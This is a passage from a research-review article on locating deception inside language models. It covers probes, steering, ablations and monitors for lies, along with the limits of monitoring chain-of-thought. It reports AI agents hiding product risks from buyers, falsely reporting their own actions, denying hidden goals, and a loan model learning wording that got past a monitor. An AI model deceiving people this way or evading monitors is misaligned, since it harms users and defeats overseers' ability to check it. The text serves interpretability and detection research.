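The location is different in other models. The critical layers are at 24–29% of depth in Llama-2-70B and 31–47% in Llama-3.1-8B. When Huan and colleagues repeated their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, they found a similar mechanism at layers 13 to 23, or 46–82% of depth. An investigator who searched one of these models only at the depths found in another could easily miss the mechanism.

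### Why the signal is strongest later

Huan and colleagues also measured which layers show signs of lying. They compared the model's activity on 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for a lie and the other for the truth, and found the main direction of difference at each layer. The "lying signal" of a token is how far its vector points along that direction. In their example, the signal was minimal up to layer 10, varied widely from layer 10 to 15 and was strongest from layer 15 to 30. The layers that matter most for producing the lie therefore come before those where the signal is strongest.

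They suggest that the middle layers form a rough version of the lie and the later ones refine it. That may be right, but the signal could also persist without being refined, just as the feature in the toy network stayed readable after layer 2 wrote it. Residual stream vectors also tend to grow longer with depth, which can raise a score of this kind even if honest and dishonest activity become no easier to tell apart.

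The two measurements also come from different tokens. The ablations changed activity before a one-word answer, while the signal comes from the words of a longer answer. By then the model is processing false statements it has already written, so the later signal may partly be a response to that text. Measuring the signal at the template tokens, on the same prompts as the ablations, would show how much of the gap is due to depth.

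The strongest signal is not necessarily the most reliable. Huan and colleagues chose layers 10 to 15 for steering because the direction separated all 200 pairs correctly there. A monitor could therefore work well in these layers, which help to cause the lie, even though the signal is weaker there.

A monitor at the template tokens in these layers could raise an alarm before the model writes anything, but it might also flag a model that is told to lie but doesn't. Yang and colleagues found one direction along which failed attempts at lying looked like successful lies, and another along which they looked like honest answers. The first direction seems to reflect the instruction to lie, and the second seems to reflect whether the model actually lies, so a monitor would need the second to avoid these false alarms.

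A monitor that reads the words of the answer in the later layers might catch a false statement regardless of what caused it. But it would flag a lie only after the lie had begun, and it might also flag fiction. Its readings would also be a poor guide to which attention heads to change.

### Longer answers and a sales agent

Huan and colleagues tested whether their findings extend beyond one-word lies. When they told the model to invent an answer about who Jeff Bezos is, it described him as a cook from New Orleans. When they removed 20 heads, it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon. The heads therefore affect at least some longer answers, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often removing them works.

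They also built a sales agent that talked with a simulated buyer for three rounds and was not told to lie. In one conversation, it was selling a cycling helmet that causes severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users. When a buyer with sensitive skin asked about this, the agent said that "only a tiny fraction" of customers had had any problems. When the researchers steered the agent towards honesty, using the direction found from instructed lies, it disclosed the risk in its first reply. Its honesty score rose from 4 to 7 out of 10, and its sales score from 3 to 4. Across 20 sales personalities, steering towards honesty usually reduced sales, but by less than prompting the agent to be equally honest.

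A direction learned from instructed lies can therefore reduce lies told for a sale, which suggests that the two kinds of lie have something in common, but not necessarily the same cause. Steering a layer towards honesty may change the answer even if the model didn't prepare the lie at that layer. Huan and colleagues did not remove any heads from the sales agent or disable its template tokens, so we don't know whether its lies pass through the same scratchpad. Repeating those ablations in the sales conversations, with the heads chosen beforehand, would test this directly.

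### Lies without an instruction

Several studies from 2026 intervene on deception that no prompt requested, though none locates it layer by layer. Yang and colleagues gave the model roles such as a car salesman who must make the sale. The truth direction rotated in these lies too. They also trained a classifier on activity from all layers to distinguish lies from two kinds of honest answer. It was 82% accurate on the role-playing cases, and 68% accurate when trained only on instructed lies (guessing would give 33%). But they patched only instructed lies, so they did not test the heads in layers 13 to 15 on role-playing lies.

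*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tested steering on spontaneous deception, where the model was not instructed to deceive. The experimenters took one set of directions from the last token of the prompt and another from the response, then subtracted each direction in layers 19 to 32. The table shows the average judge-rated deception score at medium steering strength.

| Direction subtracted | Fabrication | Omission |
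|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Instructed deception, from the prompt | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| Instructed deception, from the response | 2.0 | 26.3 |
| Spontaneous deception, from the prompt | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Spontaneous deception, from the response | 20.4 | 55.2 |

For both kinds of deception, the directions from the prompt worked better than those from the response. The direction from spontaneously deceptive responses increased deception, although it reduced deception at half the strength. This pattern fits the idea that much of the activity during a lie results from the lie rather than causing it. However, fabrication was rare to begin with, and random directions gave scores from 4.1 to 10.5. The experiment also steered 14 layers at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

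*The Agent Knew* (2026) also found that a direction that detects lies well does not necessarily help stop them. In AI agents that gave false reports about their own actions, the directions that best detected the lies either failed to reduce them or made the reports unusable. A separate honesty direction reduced the share of false reports from 77% to 52% in 196 new episodes, while a random direction left it at 75%.

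In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), activity before an agent's decision predicted whether the agent would deceive, and steering agents flagged by a detector made them more honest. But the strongest steering also produced more invalid outcomes, and according to the paper, these interventions are too broad to isolate the mechanism.

To trace a strategic lie, an experimenter needs two prompts that differ only in something the lie depends on. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) offers a candidate pair, in which models play a trading system that has profited from inside information and must report to a manager. In one prompt, the manager already knows about the tip, so a denial can't mislead her. In the other, she knows only what the system reports.

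When the manager did not know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher in Qwen 3.6 27B. The effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question. With positive wording it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, but with negative wording it was only 8 and 1. Shkolnikov did not examine individual layers. Researchers could patch activity between the versions where the manager does and does not know, layer by layer, to find where the manager's knowledge affects the answer.

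### When written reasoning turns deceptive

Some choices do not exist inside the model until it writes them down. Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could have made a choice of its own. When he later asked which option they had picked, the answers varied. But once a run had written down a random choice, its later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

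When a model reasons before it acts, chance can affect whether it lies. The layers set the probability of each possible next token, a random draw picks one, and the layers then build on that token. Two runs from the same prompt can therefore diverge solely because of a draw. In such cases, no layer explains by itself why one run lied and the other did not.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, look for the sentence at which deception becomes likely. Their method, counterfactual localization, works as follows:

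1. Take a finished piece of reasoning and split it into sentences.
2. Keep the first k sentences and delete the rest.
3. Let the model continue from there 50 times.
4. Count how many of the continuations end in deception.
5. Repeat with other values of k and look for a sudden jump.

The deception rate after sentence k is

p(k) = (number of deceptive continuations) / 50

Suppose 12 of the 50 continuations are deceptive after sentence 20, and 41 after sentence 21. The rate rises from 0.24 to 0.82, so writing sentence 21 made deception much more likely. Merrill and Srivastava call a rise of more than 0.3 a commitment juncture. With 50 samples, the standard error is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.07, for a single rate and about 0.10 for the difference between two rates, so a rise of 0.3 is unlikely to be noise.

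Testing every sentence would take a lot of computation, since each piece of reasoning averaged between 43 and 70 sentences. The researchers first used a binary search to find roughly where the rate passes 0.5, then focused on the interval with the largest rise. This took about 15 tests for each piece of reasoning.

They applied the method to four reasoning models in five situations where deception gives the model an advantage but the prompt does not ask for it. In one, a used-car seller can hide a known defect from a buyer. In another, a card player can lie about which cards are face down. The program running each situation has all the hidden information, so it can label deception automatically. The labels are imperfect because, in a maze game, for example, any advice that departs from a shortest route counts as deceptive, even if the model only made a mistake.

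| Model | Deceptive cases with a juncture | Average position in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% |

When a model commits abruptly to deception, it usually does so after the halfway point. But in three of the four models, most deceptive cases had no abrupt commitment. In those cases, the rate of deception may have risen gradually, or the situation may have made deception likely from the start. An investigator who looked only for a decisive sentence would miss these cases.

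People could often recognise the decisive sentence. The majority predicted deception in 26% of cases when the excerpt stopped just before that sentence, and in 79% when the excerpt included it.

### How far the signals transfer

Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to recognise deceptive junctures in four of the situations and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used only the words performed close to chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.54. The vocabulary depends on the situation, with words like "commission" in financial advice and "conceal" in car sales. Classifiers based on the last layer's activity scored 0.65 to 0.71, and those based on attention scored 0.64 to 0.73.

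The most useful attention features measured how strongly the model attended to its current sentence compared with earlier text, and how this balance shifted between sentences. Useful features came from early, middle and late layers, so they do not point to one depth. They are evidence of a signal that recurs across situations, but it is too weak for reliable detection. The activity classifiers used only the last layer, so they cannot show whether an earlier layer would have worked better.

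To look for causes, the researchers compared the deceptive sentence after a juncture with an honest continuation of the same preceding text. They estimated how much each attention head contributed to the difference, chose a small set of heads using the card game, and patched honest activity into those heads in the other situations. The table shows how far this reduced the average probability of each token in the deceptive sentence. The last column is a control that used activity from unrelated deceptive sentences instead.

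| Model | Heads patched | Reduction with honest activity | Reduction with unrelated deceptive activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 of 784 | 52.8% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 of 1,024 | 30.7% | 21.0% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 of 1,920 | 48.2% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 of 1,536 | 77.3% | 69.1% |

The two Qwen models provide the best evidence that these heads help produce deception in several situations. In GPT-OSS-20B, unrelated deceptive activity worked almost as well as honest activity, so most of the effect may come from disrupting the sentence. The measure also covers only one exact sentence, so a model that becomes less likely to write it could still deceive in other words.

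Steering gives a more direct test because it measures whether the model goes on to deceive. Merrill and Srivastava steered the selected heads of R1-Distill Qwen-7B towards honesty for 50 tokens, starting just before a juncture. The average deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. The steering stopped after those 50 tokens, so the model could still turn to deception later.

Even this result needs a comparison with random changes. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, and that disturbing the input, the output or the internal activity often makes a model switch back to an honest answer. An intervention that stops a lie may therefore have acted on its cause, or may only have disrupted an unstable answer. In *The Agent Knew*, random directions had almost no effect, which helps to rule out the second explanation there.

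*The Agent Knew* also supports looking for the decision in the reasoning. Steering only the agent's reasoning reduced false reports from 79% to 56%, about as much as steering both the reasoning and the report. Steering only the report made the agent repeat itself.

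## Does the order of stages narrow the search?

The order of stages can narrow the search for a lie to a range of layers, at least when a model works out the lie in one pass from information about the truth, the listener and its own goal. A model that gives a false answer out of habit may not need to combine that information. Some newer models also run the same layers repeatedly, so investigators can't use a layer number alone to determine when something happens in them. Researchers have few examples they can confidently call strategic deception, which makes it hard to check where it forms.

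### The window between ingredients and output

Each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A choice to deceive that depends on several ingredients must therefore come after the last of them becomes available, and before the model has settled its answer. Let t, b and g be the layers where the truth, the listener's belief and the goal first become available in the form that the choice uses. If the model has settled its answer by layer o, the choice happens at a layer c where

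max(t, b, g) ≤ c ≤ o

(The choice can share a layer with the last ingredient, because a feed-forward block can use what attention has just added.)

Suppose a 32-layer model plays a vacuum-cleaner salesperson. The goal of making a sale is available at layer 6, the vacuum's twenty-minute battery life at layer 9, and the customer's ignorance of the battery life at layer 12. If the model has settled its answer by layer 22, the choice of whether to deceive the customer must happen in layers 12 to 22, which are 11 of the 32 layers.

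The argument also holds when the ingredients come from different tokens. Within the network, information moves only upwards through the layers and forwards through the text, so if layer 20 computes something at the product's name, later tokens can use it only from layer 21 onwards.

The evidence on instructed lies fits this argument. In Llama-3.1-8B, the components that mattered most for lying came before the layers where the lie was most visible. But this tests only part of the argument, because a model can lie on instruction without representing what the listener believes or having a goal of its own.

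The edges of the window are also hard to find. A linear probe might first detect the customer's ignorance at layer 16, although the network had already used that information at layer 12 in a form the probe could not detect. An investigator who trusted the probe would start the search at too late a layer.

### How much reasoning fits in one pass

Limited depth also restricts how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do before it has to write something down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations a model can perform without passing through a readable intermediate step, such as a written word.

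Calculating opaque depth means breaking the network into simple operations with at most two inputs each, then counting operations that can run at the same time as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at once and then the two results. Adding 4,096 numbers takes 12. By this count, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model has an opaque depth of at most 4,490, and the 27-billion-parameter model has at most 11,662. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its upper bound on depth is less than three times as high.

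Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of each token's vector, S is the number of tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, processing a text of 200 tokens, has a depth of about 32 × (48 + 8 + 17) = 2,336. If the model writes 10,000 words of reasoning, this figure increases only a little, because the count restarts at each written token.

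A long plan should therefore have to pass through the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory that shallow circuits cannot solve certain general planning problems if some widely believed conjectures hold. The result applies as problems grow without limit, so it does not show which plans are too long for 2,336 steps. Denying a known fact probably takes very few steps. The depth limit is more relevant to an elaborate strategy, such as keeping a false story consistent while several people check it.

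A plan may be unreadable even if it passes through the text. Sheffield and colleagues count written reasoning as readable if the model first learned to write by predicting human-made text, even if later training made that reasoning hard to follow. They chose this rule so that developers could calculate depth before training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in principle hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

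### Habits and scattered choices

A model may give a false answer without making the kind of choice the window depends on. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish strategic deception from conditioned deception, which is a learned response to a cue. For example, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model needs to recognise the name, but it does not need to represent what Alice knows or what it would gain by misleading her.

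Conditioned deception can also look sophisticated. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. It was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this concealment, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. If it was a habit, the bias could begin as soon as the network recognised a nationality, perhaps in the first few layers.

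A standing goal, one that training has built into the weights, weakens the argument less. Such a goal may not become available at any particular layer, so g drops out of the formula. But if the choice depends on the truth and the listener's belief, it must still come after the layers where those become available. The probes that detect "sleeper agent" models so accurately may be detecting that the model recognizes its trigger, rather than a decision. Anthropic, which built the probes, leaves open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to detect.

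The choice can also be spread over many tokens. A model acting as a salesperson might first write a vague phrase about "impressive battery life", which makes an honest figure slightly less likely in the next sentence. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so every later pass has its own window and starts with part of the choice already made. Merrill and Srivastava found no single decisive sentence in most deceptive cases for three of their four models, as we would expect if the choice often builds up gradually.

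### Backup components

Even when a lie forms inside the window, removing the responsible component may have little effect. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers disabled an attention layer in the language model Chinchilla 7B as it recalled facts, and another layer increased its contribution, partly making up for the loss. Chinchilla did this even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach the rest to compensate.

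*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how to measure the compensation. Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2. Later components restored the other 0.3. A ranking based on removal would put this head below one that contributes 0.3 and has no backup.

Only later layers can respond to a removal, so the backup may lie beyond the layers being examined. An investigator who disables components in layers 12 to 22 might find that the network still lies because layer 25 has taken over, and wrongly conclude that the search covered the wrong layers. It helps to measure each component's contribution in the intact network before removing it, and to test components in groups, as Ma and Rui had to do with the heads that carried a rhyme.

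### Finding a computation and changing it

One reason to locate a lie is to stop the model from telling it, but the best place to intervene may not be where the computation happens. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this with stored facts. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, had suggested that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store facts. In the experiments, editing weights in other layers could overwrite a fact, and the tracing results did not help identify which layer would be best to edit.

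They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. For one of these, tracing results were related to the edit's success, but the choice of layer predicted it much better. Some layers seem to be easier to edit than others, regardless of where the fact appears to be stored. Locating a fact can still be useful. Tracing shows where activity carries the fact during one run, whereas an edit has to change the weights so that the model uses a new fact in every later run.

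*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the reverse question of whether a successful intervention shows where a computation happens. In the six-layer toy network, swapping the feature at layer 3 or 4 flips the answer, although neither layer computes or uses the feature, so a successful intervention may be poor evidence of location. Likewise, steering made Huan's sales agent more honest without revealing where its lies formed. An investigator who wants to stop a lie should therefore test interventions across many layers, including layers outside the window.

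### A worked search

A model with 32 layers that reads 200 tokens has 32 × 200 = 6,400 sites, counting each combination of layer and token as one. If the investigator can narrow the search to six layers, 1,200 sites remain. If the lie also forms at four template tokens, as instructed lies seemed to in Llama-3.1-8B, 24 remain.

A computer can test 6,400 sites on a small model fairly quickly, so narrowing the search helps more by reducing false hits than by saving computing time. Suppose the test wrongly flags one in 1,000 sites where no lie forms but never misses a site where one does. Suppose also that 50% of lies form at the 24 sites, 20% elsewhere in the six layers, and 30% in other layers. Before the search, there is a 20% chance that the answer is a lie. All these figures are invented for the example.

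| Where the investigator looks | Sites | Expected false hits | Share of lies that form there | Chance of a lie if the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 6,400 | 6.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Six layers | 1,200 | 1.2 | 70% | 7% |
| Four template tokens in those layers | 24 | 0.02 | 50% | 11% |

The smallest search almost never raises a false alarm, so a hit there is strong evidence of a lie. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence of honesty, because it only lowers the chance of a lie from 20% to 11%. The calculation for the last row is (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), where 0.5 is the share of lies that form elsewhere and 0.8 is the chance, before the search, that the answer was honest.

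The result depends heavily on the mix of lies. If most were strategic and only one in ten lies formed at those 24 sites, finding nothing there would lower the chance of a lie only from 20% to 18%. Those sites are the right place to look for instructed lies, but searching them would reveal almost nothing about the others.

Coverage can also be lower in a different model, since the layers that matter for instructed lies are deeper in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B. Training pressure can also change where a signal appears. A sensible search would start with the 24 sites and widen if it found nothing, because the deceptive computation could be elsewhere.

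### When layers repeat

The window is less useful for locating a computation if a model runs the same layers more than once. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, passes its internal state through a block of layers several times before it produces a token. If it runs eight layers four times, there are 32 steps of processing but only eight sets of weights. A choice that forms at the twentieth step is in the fourth layer on the third loop. Disabling that layer throughout the run would affect four steps, including some that produce inputs to the choice.

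In latent reasoning, a model feeds a vector back to its first layer in place of a written word. Coconut, an experimental method from Meta, uses the final vector from one pass as the input to the next. Layer 3 on the tenth pass therefore comes after layer 30 on the ninth and can use its result, even though the model has written no text in between. The choice must still come after whatever it depends on, but the range of steps to search may now include every layer several times.

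Looping and latent reasoning also loosen the depth limit. By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, looping the 32-layer model from the earlier calculation four times would raise its opaque depth from 2,336 to 9,344, while ten steps of latent reasoning would raise it to 23,360. They found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, so even a fairly small latent-reasoning model could exceed all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that if a model can also save unreadable vectors and return to them in later conversations, its number of layers and the length of the text no longer limit the depth.

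Some designs are harder to classify, such as DiffusionGemma, which drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its opaque depth is only 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts count as readable. If they do not, the depth is multiplied by roughly the number of steps, usually 12 to 16 and at most 48.

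This may already matter for leading models. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4. Astra's written reasoning is much less useful for monitoring than its predecessors', but the cause is unclear. Even if total depth increased only slightly, Astra could still use loops, which make a layer number ambiguous.

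### Which examples count as strategic deception?

To test whether strategic lies form inside the window, researchers need examples that they know are strategic. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are lacking, because labelling one requires knowing what a model believes and wants. Strategic lies are hard to distinguish from habitual responses and from role-play. In one test, a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asked about a possible security breach. The model wrote a false reassurance along with descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked the model who would most likely write prompts from the same benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

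A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it usually maintained this claim even when questioned. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" would be false but not a lie.

Any map of layers can mislead if its dataset of "deception" includes habits, fiction and sincere mistakes, because the layer with the strongest average signal may be the one that recognises fiction. Strategic lies may also not share a mechanism. Smith and colleagues compare them to a tactic in a chess program that searches through moves. The program may often play the same kind of attack even though no component represents it and each instance comes from a separate search. If strategic deception arose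 this way, it could recur in a model's behaviour without having a consistent location in the model.

Training a model to hold a secret does not fully solve the problem. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of models trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that most of them believed what they were supposedly hiding. A model may have learned the denial as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and affected other tasks. One had learned that its user was a woman and was supposed to deny knowing this. When she asked it to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it used the feminine forms.

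On these models, detectors that did not read the reasoning had median balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. Guessing gives 0.5. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. They point out that such selection is hard to avoid, because proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection.

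Another response is to train a detector on easier lies and hope that it works on harder ones. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried this by fine-tuning language models to detect lies. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the fine-tuned models barely outperformed models that were only prompted with what to look for.

The best reply so far comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), who avoid the question of intent. In *Telling FIBS*, they try to detect statements that a model believes are false, and accept any of three kinds of evidence for the belief:

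- The text before the answer clearly states the truth.
- The model gives the true answer once the experimenters remove a pressure to say something else.
- The model has done well in training that it could not have done well in without learning the fact.

The vacuum-cleaner case meets the first condition if the prompt states that the battery lasts twenty minutes, regardless of whether the model had the goal of making the sale.

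Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a falsehood, usually one a reader could identify from the text. They then tested whether the probes could recognise falsehoods that depended on what a model privately believed. Two models denied having a hidden goal in the same visible text, but only one was lying. A probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, five scores were between 0.904 and 0.997, two were just above 0.8 and one was 0.63.

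This is strong evidence that some hidden beliefs are readable, and seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had struggled with them. But the test again included only lies that the written reasoning confirmed. A simpler method, which compared how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had been truthful, scored a median of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the main probe. The probe therefore had little or no advantage over asking the model on this test.

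One of the eight models shows that the problem of changing beliefs remains. It promoted a fictional company to business customers but not to users of the free version. The probe detected 94% of its false denials to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from a failure of the probe.

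The probes in *Telling FIBS* also work without identifying the right layer, because they use activity from six layers between 30% and 90% of the network's depth. The main probe combines activity from these layers across many tokens at the end of the conversation. For detection, covering a wide range may be safer than relying on a narrow window. To test whether such a window exists, researchers could compare single layers and tokens on the matched denials, where the words are the same and only the belief differs. This would still only map known falsehoods. To find where strategy enters, they would need a further comparison, such as one with a listener who already knows the truth.
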